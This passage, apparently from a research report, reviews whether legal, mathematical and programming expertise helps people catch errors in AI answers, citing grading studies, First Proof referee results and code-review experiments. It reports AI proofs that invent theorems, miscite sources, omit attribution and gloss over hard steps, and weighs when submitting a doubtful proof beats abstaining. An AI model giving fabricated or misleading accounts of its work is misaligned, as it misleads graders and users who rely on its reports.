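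The incident counts can't show whether lawyers or people representing themselves have the higher error rate unless we know how many such documents each group filed. To use invented totals, if lawyers had filed 18,000 and people representing themselves 6,400, the 18 and 64 incidents would mean error rates of 0.1% for lawyers and 1% for the others. If lawyers had filed 1,800 and the others 64,000, those rates would be reversed.

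The count of incidents is also incomplete, because an invented case enters a database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it and someone finds the decision. The misdescribed and outdated authorities that are hardest to spot are probably missing most often.

Even a true rate wouldn't measure how well lawyers judge answers, since many never read what they filed, and time and money also matter. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 114 cases involving attorneys and found that they overwhelmingly came from solo or small firms, where fewer colleagues can check a brief. The cases show that a law degree and the threat of punishment don't guarantee that anyone opens the sources. An employer who wants lawyers to check citations should make it a separate, recorded task.

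### Experienced judges and irrelevant numbers

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, tested more directly whether legal experience removes anchoring, a bias in which a number pulls people's estimates towards it even when it is uninformative. The researchers asked American magistrate judges how much they would award a badly injured man. Some also read that the defendant had asked to have the case dismissed because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was plainly unreasonable, yet those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the others.

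In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave average sentences of about five months, and those who rolled 9 about eight. Across the paper's experiments, expertise and experience didn't reduce the effect.

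A criminal sentence or a damages award has no single correct value, so an anchor can easily shift it. A lawyer who knows that the period in the deposit rule is 30 days has much less reason to move towards a different number. The experiments are therefore more relevant to scoring an answer's quality than to deciding whether it states the law correctly. Nagl reports that graders are also drawn towards a grade they have already seen. Anyone who asks a lawyer for an independent score should hide earlier scores from her, including an AI's.

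### The missing comparison

There is very little direct evidence on whether legal training protects graders. Schneiders and colleagues tested laypeople without an answer key, and the grading studies tested lawyers but no laypeople. None of these studies gave both groups the same AI answers with known errors, so they can't show how much better lawyers are at catching errors, or which errors they miss.

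A study could build on the deposit example. Tenants, general lawyers and housing specialists could each grade 40 answers to housing questions, 20 of them sound and four with each of the five kinds of error. The study would use the crossed design for parents and paediatricians, with plain English and formal legal language replacing the plain and clinical wordings. The answer key would have to accept any defensible reading of the law.

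For half the answers, graders could use a free database of statutes and cases that would record what they opened. The record would distinguish lawyers who never looked at the source from those who read it and still accepted the wrong answer, two groups that are mixed together in court filings. A rule requiring lawyers to check sources might be enough for the first group, but the second would need to know more about the field.

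## Mathematics: who finds the flaw in a proof

A grader can check a legal answer against the statute but often has little to look up for a new proof, because the argument itself is the evidence that the result is true. In principle, anyone who can follow each step can check the proof, but written proofs leave out many of their reasons, and the reader has to supply them.

A proof might state that *n* is odd and so *n*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The unstated reason is that an odd number can be written as 2*k* + 1, and its square is 4(*k*² + *k*) + 1. To check even this small step, a grader has to notice that it needs a reason, work out the reason, and decide whether it holds. A novice may never notice that a reason is missing, while an expert may supply a good one that the writer didn't have, much as the baseball experts filled in the unstated result of a play.

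### A false step on the way to a true conclusion

Two studies of how people read mathematical proofs used the flawed argument below, shortened here to six steps. It is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do.

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together and add 4. Call the result *a*.
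3. Then *a* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
4. Every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1.
5. No prime on the list divides *a*, because each one divides the product but not 4.
6. So *a* has no prime factor that leaves remainder 1. This contradicts step 4, so the list can't be finite.

Step 3 is stated without a reason, but a reader can find one. The product of numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 also leaves remainder 1, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Step 4 can't be justified because it is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3.

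Step 4 is tempting because it resembles two true statements. The first is that multiplying primes that leave remainder 1 gives a number that leaves remainder 1, and a hasty reader can easily assume the converse. The second is the same claim as Step 4 but about remainder 3, which is the key step in a well-known proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3. Trying a few examples might not expose the error, since 5, 13, 17 and 25 all fit the false claim.

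The mistake ruins the argument. If 5 and 13 were the only primes of this kind, *a* would be 5 × 13 + 4 = 69, which is 3 × 23. Both factors leave remainder 3, so there is no contradiction. But the theorem is true, so a grader who only checked the conclusion against a textbook would accept the proof.

All 20 mathematicians who read this proof in the two studies rejected it, while 8 of 18 undergraduates accepted it.

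### What mathematicians and undergraduates accepted

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) was the first direct comparison of experts and beginners reading proofs. In the study, 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University read six short proofs with no time limit. Five of the proofs had appeared in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), a study of eight mathematicians. The first four of the six are attempts to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 3, so is *n*. The table shows how many people judged each proof valid.

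| Proof | Main issue | Undergraduates (of 18) | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians (of 12) | Weber's mathematicians (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra that contradicts its own claim | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Sound but awkwardly written | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Leaves out the key reason | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Assumes what it should prove | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Relies on several unstated assumptions | 11 | 6 | not used |
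| 6 | The false step about remainders | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The undergraduates wrongly accepted the three proofs with clear mistakes in 28 of 54 verdicts, about the rate expected by chance. The mathematicians did so in none of their 36 verdicts. Few comparisons in medicine or law show such a large advantage for experts.

The undergraduates' correct verdicts may also overstate their skill at checking proofs, since they only had to choose "valid" or "invalid". Weber describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of those six had a legitimate mathematical reason.

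The mathematicians were also strict. If we count Proof 2 as the one sound proof, they accepted it about as often as the undergraduates did (58% and 61%). With the usual correction for rates of zero, their *d′* is about 2.4 and their *c* about 1.0, compared with 0.2 and −0.2 for the undergraduates. One sound proof is too few to measure a threshold well. Inglis and Alcock also didn't score verdicts as right or wrong, because they considered the validity of Proofs 2, 3 and 5 open to dispute.

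### Where experts look

Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read six proofs. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent a similar total time on formulas (370 and 349 seconds), but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between the formulas, such as "thus" and "suppose", which express most of the logic.

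The mathematicians also moved between lines more often than the undergraduates (79 times per proof, against 53), mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, as someone looking for a missing reason would. In Proof 6, they looked back at the previous line an average of 14.9 more times when a step needed a reason than when it didn't, compared with 5.0 more times for the undergraduates. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted. Six of the proof's eight transitions between lines needed a reason, so a reader who looked back more often everywhere would also get a larger difference.

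So a page of neat algebra could be a surface cue for a layperson or a student. Inglis and Alcock cite a study in which school pupils expected algebraic arguments to earn the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense. The eye movements don't establish that formulas caused the undergraduates to accept flawed proofs. Testing that would require writing the same flawed proof with more symbols and with fewer, and showing each group both versions.

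Experts' descriptions of how they read are unreliable. Several mathematicians in Weber's study said they first skim a proof for its structure and then go back over the details. Those in Inglis and Alcock's study typically didn't reach the last line until half their reading time had passed. One of them said afterwards that she scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. An employer who wants to know how a grader checks proofs can find out more reliably by watching her check a flawed one than by asking her.

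### How much of a proof gets checked

Weber asked his eight mathematicians to think aloud. They came to 225 statements that could be judged true or false. They accepted 122 at once without comment, accepted 77 after pausing, rejected 20 and couldn't settle 6.

The mathematicians worked out something close to a full proof for only 15 of those 77. They gave an informal reason for 33 and relied on examples for 19. In six of those 19 cases, they accepted a statement because they had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one. Twice, they accepted a statement after checking a single example. One mathematician tested a claim about powers of 3 by calculating 3² + 1 = 10 and moved on. The claim was true, but one successful example would also have supported the false step about remainders.

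These shortcuts worked well on short proofs, where nobody accepted a clear mistake. But they depend on knowing the field well enough to sense which statements are likely to be true. None of the eight mathematicians did research in number theory, the subject of all the proofs, though it mattered to the work of some. One said that he trusts his intuition in his own field but has to check every step in an unfamiliar one. Another said that he would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field. Unfamiliarity could therefore make one mathematician stricter and another more lenient. Four of the eight couldn't confirm a valid proof about perfect numbers, and most of those four declined to give a verdict.

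Six of the eight also said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four of them were more inclined to assume an odd-looking step was wrong if a student had written it. A grader who thinks of a language model as a careless student will reject odd steps quickly. One who thinks of it as a brilliant colleague will work to make sense of them, which is better for learning mathematics but riskier for grading.

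### Missed errors or different standards

When 12 mathematicians split six to six over a half-page proof, some may have missed an error, or they may have seen the same thing and disagreed about whether it was acceptable. An employer needs to know which happened, because more careful reading would fix missed errors, but only a clearer instruction would resolve the disagreement.

In Weber's study, the mathematicians applied different standards to Proof 3. It goes straight from "*n* × *n* is a multiple of 3" to "*n* is a multiple of 3". All eight mathematicians noticed the jump and knew the theorem that justifies it (a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors). Five still judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one said it depended on whether the student had already learned the theorem. The undergraduates in the later study rejected this proof more often than the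 mathematicians did, perhaps because they couldn't fill the gap themselves, though the difference could be due to chance.

Proof 5 is harder to classify. The usual rule for integrating a power of *x* doesn't work for 1/*x*, because it would require dividing by zero. The proof uses the rule for powers close to −1 and shows that the answers approach the natural logarithm, which is the correct result. For *x* = 2 and a power of −0.99, for example, the formula gives 0.6956, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.6931. But the proof doesn't justify assuming that the integrals approach the integral of 1/*x* just because the functions being integrated approach 1/*x*. One mathematician worried that the proof might be circular, because it lacked definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm. Another thought it "probably valid" but with many hidden assumptions.

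Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a disputed calculus proof. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians gave for rejecting it, and most still accepted it. This suggests they had not simply overlooked the problem.

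This suggests that the mathematicians disagreed because they held different standards, but it isn't conclusive. People may defend a verdict because they have already given it. Those who rejected the proof were also more confident than those who accepted it, as we would expect if some who accepted it suspected they had missed something. Because everyone judged the same disputed proof, the survey can't show whether applied mathematicians are worse at finding errors or only have looser standards for what counts as a proof.

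Missed errors explain little of the disagreement among experts about short proofs. The employer's instructions should therefore state what a proof may assume. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models grade university-level proofs, does this with two sets of marking criteria. One is modelled on an undergraduate course and relies on its textbook's definitions. Under the other, a proof only has to be fundamentally correct and may assume what experts commonly know. Proof 3 could fail under the first set and pass under the second without any grader making a mistake.

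### When the proof comes from an AI

Missed errors are a much bigger danger in an AI's attempt at a research problem than in a short textbook proof. The attempt can run to a dozen dense pages, and only a few people may know the subject well enough to check it.

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems its contributors have solved but not published. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, and its chief scientist said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

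Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five attempts as probably correct, based on feedback from experts. OpenAI had at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct too, but came to believe it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. People with strong mathematical skills and access to experts had therefore accepted a wrong proof. It is unclear from the post whether a specialist in that problem's field had checked the attempt before OpenAI published it, so the mistake may show the limits of general mathematical ability more than those of specialist knowledge. For some problems, OpenAI staff had picked the best of several attempts, which tends to favour the most convincing one.

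The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI models make different mistakes from students. The models may bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation, or cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some of the first batch's solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", so they introduced formal refereeing for the next one.

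### What the second-batch referees found

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 specialists graded 39 solutions from four AI systems in June 2026. Two or three referees read each solution, knowing that it came from an AI but not which system had produced it. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

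The organisers told referees to count an error as minor, rather than major, if they were confident that a mathematician who knew the field could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. They also ruled that no correct and comprehensible solution could be rated below "minor revisions", however badly written it was, so no referee could have failed Proof 2 for its style.

The editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Their summaries mention disagreements only between neighbouring ratings. For one solution in computability theory, one referee asked for minor revisions, while another found it essentially flawless but noted that its description of its own strategy was misleading or even false. The description did no harm because the technical details were correct.

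Referees debated whether another solution, about structures called matroids, needed major revisions or should be rejected. It relied on a "fact" that it attributed to two works, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they spent a long time trying to find out how. Less careful experts might have accepted the claim because it seemed right.

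The referees' comments describe several kinds of flaw that could easily fool a non-specialist:

- **A missing exception.** A solution about random processes cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions are possible on a negligible set of points. The rest of the proof needed there to be no exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to locate this error.
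- **An invented theorem.** A geometry solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, and attributed it to a real paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees caught this.
- **A false lemma with a citation.** A solution in probability rested on a supporting result that didn't seem to appear in the sources it cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to it.
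- **Detail in the wrong place.** Solutions often worked through routine steps meticulously and then covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments".

These referees were much better at catching bad citations than the ten scientists who graded answers about their own papers. One likely reason is that a citation in a proof can replace a step in the argument, so checking it is part of checking the proof. A wrong page number in an answer about a scientific paper doesn't affect the main claim.

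The last kind of flaw suggests a simple instruction for graders. Before reading the proof line by line, they should write down which step they expect to be hardest, then find that step and check what reason the proof gives for it. A non-specialist may be unable to do this because she doesn't know which step is hard. She can see that a solution has twelve careful lemmas without realizing that they cover only the easy steps.

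Recognising borrowed work also required specialists. Three solutions to another geometry problem closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them omitted it from their bibliographies. A competent geometer could have confirmed that the arguments were correct without recognising their source.

First Proof doesn't show how much better specialists grade than other mathematicians, because only specialists graded the solutions. Their verdicts were also the final answer key, so an error they all missed would have gone uncounted. Still, their near-agreement is striking compared with the six-to-six split over Proof 5. The shared rules, the choice of specialists and the chance to ask one another questions may all have helped. In IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level proofs, graders gave the same score only 56.2% of the time. Their kappa was 0.40, where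 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of those graders were working outside their specialty, but the scoring also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of specialist expertise.

### Negative marks for wrong proofs

For the third batch, in October 2026, 30 reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). They could therefore record that a proof was right but badly written, which the mathematicians reading Proof 2 couldn't do. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026).

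This batch also introduced negative scores, so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a wrong proof. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to answer five problems, scoring zero on each, and got three of the other five right. Humanize, a system built on a model that anyone can download, got none right, and everything it submitted contained major errors.

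Negative scores discourage bluffing only if the graders can recognise a bluff. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a system has a 30% chance of being right. With perfect graders, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so it should submit nothing. But if the graders pass 90% of correct proofs and 40% of wrong ones, its proof has a 55% chance of passing. Its expected score is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 points, so submitting the doubtful proof is better than submitting nothing.

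### Rejecting a correct proof

A grader can also reject a correct proof because it differs from the one she expects. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI judge to compare AI proofs with published human ones. In one comparison, the human proof by Heath covered more than the statement required, including a case about cubes, and the judge marked several AI proofs wrong for omitting that case. Two experts with mathematical training reviewed the verdicts and found these AI proofs correct, because they proved exactly what the statement required.

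The judge here was a machine, but a human grader with a reference solution could make the same mistake. Several correct First Proof solutions used arguments quite different from the contributors' own. One, on the random-process problem, proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. A grader who only compared it with the human solution might have marked it down. Before rejecting a proof, a grader should identify the first step that fails. If her only objection is that the proof lacks something in the reference solution, she should check whether the problem asked for it.

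### What a computer can check

A proof checker such as Lean can search for missing reasons in the grader's place. Someone first writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It would reject the false claim about remainders because no proof of it exists. Fluent writing and distracting formulas don't affect the result.

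This has let people trust proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had been working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the proof was released as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note.

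A human still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Suppose someone wants to formalise the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and writes: "For every number *N*, there is a prime larger than *N*, and there is a prime that leaves remainder 1." Both halves sound relevant, but they can refer to different primes. The statement therefore follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes and that 5 leaves remainder 1. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but the intended theorem would remain unproved.

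Experts do make such mistakes. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised results from 50 papers by hand and reviewed them. AI models then found mistakes in the formal statements for 11 of the papers. For another seven, the models found that the published theorem itself was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Human reviewers had therefore missed a problem in more than a fifth of their own formal statements, even though a statement is far shorter than a proof. In FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had made 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

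The same question arose over OpenAI's proofs that autumn. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in September the company released a proof about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, and that other mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the original. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

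Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, didn't know about. A formal check would have confirmed that the solutions were correct, but not shown that other people had found them first.

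The best use of a specialist's time in grading formal proofs is therefore to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. She should translate the formal statement into ordinary language before she looks at the original problem, and then compare the two. Otherwise she may read the intended meaning into the formal statement.

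## Programming: experience and faulty AI code

Few programs come with a formal proof, but a programmer can check code by running it, which nobody can do with medical advice. Some studies of how people judge code let participants run it, and others only let them read it. Experience may help with one of these ways of checking but not the other.

Here is an invented Python function of the kind a chatbot might write. It takes a baby's temperature readings in order and is meant to find the length of the longest unbroken run of fever.

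```python
def longest_fever(readings):
    """Return the length of the longest run of readings above 38.0."""
    longest = 0
    current = 0
    for temperature in readings:
        if temperature > 38.0:
            current = current + 1
        else:
            longest = max(longest, current)
            current = 0
    return longest
```

While the temperature stays above 38.0, the function adds to `current`. When a normal reading arrives, it compares the run that just ended with the longest one so far, then resets `current` to zero. But if the baby still has a fever at the last reading, the function never makes this comparison for the final run. The last line should be `return max(longest, current)`.

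A novice may miss this because she doesn't know exactly when each line runs. She may assume that Python also makes the comparison when it reaches the end of the list.

An experienced programmer knows better, but she has seen this structure many times. One standard version makes the comparison after every feverish reading, and another makes it after every normal reading and once more at the end. The function follows the second version but omits that last comparison. Every line therefore looks familiar, and she may fill in the missing step as the baseball experts filled in the missing result. Or she may have made this mistake herself and look for it first. This example is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on either group.

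Programming knowledge does matter for errors at the edge of a list. *Do you really code?* (2021), a study of questions for screening programmers, included one about a program that reads past the end of its data. Of 50 programmers, 38 answered it correctly, compared with 9 of 100 non-programmers.

### Reading, running and testing

Running the fever function would expose the error only with some inputs.

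| Readings | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1, 38.4, 38.6, 37.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 37.1, 38.4, 38.6, 38.9 | 3 | 0 |
| 38.4, 38.6, 37.0, 38.3, 38.5, 38.9 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who tried only the first list would conclude that the function works. The second result is absurd, but the third looks reasonable, and someone glancing at it might not count for herself. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) gave job candidates a coding task in which a simple mistake led at random to an expected or an unexpected result. Candidates were almost 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

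Testing code is stricter than running it because the programmer decides the correct answer in advance and the computer compares the output with it. But tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Correct code that solves the problem differently may fail them.

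Studies that let people run code therefore measure something different from studies that don't. If experienced programmers catch more errors when they can run the code, they may be better at reading it, or they may only be quicker to try inputs likely to break it. When researchers supply the tests, participants don't have to detect the errors themselves. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in AI code that 917 beginners had requested, but failing tests revealed that the code was wrong. The students' success measures how well they repair faulty code, not how often they would have accepted it without the tests.

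Programmers seem to check AI code more by running it than by reading or testing it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 73% said they run the code and look at the output, and 27% said they use unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. 25% said they read every line before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

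### Judging code by reading alone

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. That figure is an average across all participants, so it doesn't show whether the more experienced ones overlooked less.

A newer experiment did look at experience. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) had 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and stops the program if it isn't. Each participant saw ten assertions in an online questionnaire, next to a function they were told to assume was correct.

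The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of about −0.3, so the programmers were poor at telling the two apart and inclined to accept. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The wrong assertion that was hardest to catch was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. The assertion didn't remove duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

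Programming experience didn't predict how accurate people were, and neither did expertise in Python or practice in writing assertions. This is the most direct evidence that experience doesn't protect people who judge AI code by reading, but the study had no true novices, since everyone could already read Python. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience. The researchers also tested experience against overall accuracy. If experienced programmers accepted fewer wrong assertions and also fewer correct ones, the two changes could cancel out.

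Ten other programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They made 11 mistakes in 50 verdicts, and in seven of those mistakes they had relied partly on intuition. Programmers who thought an assertion was wrong usually worked through an input that would make it fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A grader could also look for a failing input before accepting code. For the fever function, she would need to consider a fever that never breaks.

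Comments, the plain-language notes that programmers add to code, could be a surface cue. In the main experiment, even accurate comments didn't make people significantly better at judging assertions than no comment. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments in AI code affect experts differently. They had 173 programmers solve a problem in JavaScript, then showed them an AI solution with or without comments and let them revise their own code. The programmers borrowed about a third of a standard deviation more of the AI's code when it had comments, and this effect didn't vary significantly with expertise.

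That doesn't prove that comments sway experts and novices equally. The published figures imply a margin of error so wide that, for someone one standard deviation above average in expertise, the effect of comments could be close to zero or nearly twice the average. The expertise measure also combined self-ratings with self-reported experience. All the AI code was correct and participants could run it, so borrowing it was usually sensible. The experiment shows that comments make code more attractive, but not that they lead anyone to accept a bug.

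In programming, the best candidate for a blind spot specific to experts comes from an older experiment on human-written code. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people to predict the output of ten short Python programs. Most participants saw the code as an image, which made it hard to copy and run. People with more years of Python experience predicted more outputs perfectly overall, but were more likely to make a particular mistake on one program.

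That program picked out some numbers from each of two lists, printed them, and then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. The right answer was [8, 9, 0], but 22% of participants wrote [8], the result of comparing only the numbers picked out. One of them said afterwards that this seemed like the next logical step. Each year of Python experience multiplied the odds of this mistake by 1.44. On that estimate, about 12% of people with no Python experience would make it, compared with about 45% of those with five years.

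The result needs to be replicated, because the researchers had not predicted it and they tested many possible effects across the ten programs. The paper gives its significance level as "p < 0.5", presumably a misprint for 0.05. More than half the participants had used Python for a year or less, so the figure for five years rests on few people. Still, we would expect this result if experienced readers sometimes see the program they would have written.

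Layout misled people, with no significant difference by experience. In another program, two blank lines made the last statement look separate from the loop above it, although Python ignores blank lines. The share of people who read the statement as separate was 59% with the blank lines and 15% without them.

Eye-tracking could show whether experienced reviewers skip familiar lines, but the available studies don't. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review Python files in which some passages were labelled as AI-written, though people had written all of the code. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for complex code. The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source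 Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment with 207 people in which novices looked at code longer than experts did, but the participants were answering comprehension questions, not looking for bugs.

### Patches that had already passed the tests

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, may reject a change even if it passes the project's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) using SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI models on real problems from open-source projects. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers knew this but couldn't run the tests themselves, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

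The maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. METR uses that rate as the standard for a good patch and, after adjusting for it, estimates that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

If every adopted patch was sound, the 68% also means that the reviewers wrongly rejected about a third of the good ones. But a maintainer can reject a patch because its style is poor or the project's standards have changed, and neither makes the code wrong. METR therefore recorded whether the main reason for each rejection was poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to fix the problem. An employer should do the same, because a rejection for style doesn't show whether the grader can find errors.

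Maintainers probably noticed some problems, such as a change that would break a distant part of the project, because they knew the project well. METR didn't ask equally experienced outsiders to review the same patches, so we can't tell how much that knowledge added. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may produce fewer bad patches.

Trained reviewers miss bugs too. In OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT study, a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review it. The study didn't compare the contractors with less trained people, so it doesn't show how much their training helped. Giving reviewers an automated list of problems can also limit what they find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from such a list found barely any planted faults that weren't already on it.

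### Which kind of knowledge helps

"Experienced programmer" can mean someone who has programmed for many years, knows the language well, knows the project well, or knows how attackers exploit software. If only narrow knowledge protects graders, each kind of experience should help mainly with the errors it covers. Maintainers would catch patches that break other parts of their project, and people trained in security would catch vulnerabilities. No one appears to have given the same faulty AI code to all these groups, so the evidence comes from separate studies.

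Knowing the programming language helped people predict what short programs do, apart from one mistake it made more likely, but it didn't help them judge assertions. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small study, programmers tried to repair faulty programs with or without a language model, using software that can prove whether a repair is correct. Experts often recognised the model's invented answers and ignored them, while novices were at serious risk of failing. The proof software would have rejected any wrong repair, so experts' knowledge mainly saved them from pursuing bad suggestions. A grader without such software would need that knowledge more.

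Knowing about a specific attack seems to help reviewers find security flaws. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gave 146 people code to review that contained one of two flaws. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form. The other was a failure to check a quantity that a user enters, which suggests no obvious attack. At first, 45% of participants found the flaw in their code, and they were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection flaw than the quantity flaw. Another 14% found the flaw after the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability. Of the 41% who never found it, nine in ten had the quantity flaw.

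The 14% evidently had the knowledge they needed but hadn't used it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem among 150 reviewers, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, and adding a checklist didn't significantly improve on that. The effect is much larger than any that the studies here found for experience, and the instruction costs nothing. Reviewers who expect a vulnerability may also raise more false alarms, so an employer who tries this should include some safe code to check for them.

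In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers working with AI assistants, a developer with about a year and a half of experience caught a critical flaw in a program's user permissions that more senior participants missed. The researchers credit specific security knowledge and deliberate checking habits rather than seniority, but one developer's success could also be luck.

A larger experiment seems to show the opposite. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 developers wrote part of a web application without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5 for security. Developers with more years of general programming experience scored somewhat higher, but those who reported security experience did not.

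| Average security score | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Some security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

These developers were writing code, not grading it, and they could run what they wrote. High scorers might have spotted Gemini's mistakes, or they might have received better code from it. The difference between people with and without security experience wasn't statistically significant. People who had programmed for many years had usually used Python for many years too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of general experience from that of knowing Python.

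"Security experience" was also a loose category that included anyone who had taken a course in security or worked on it in their spare time. The groups with and without this experience scored the same even when they didn't use AI, so the label didn't identify people who could write more secure code. The experiment therefore can't show whether real security skill would have protected participants from Gemini's errors.

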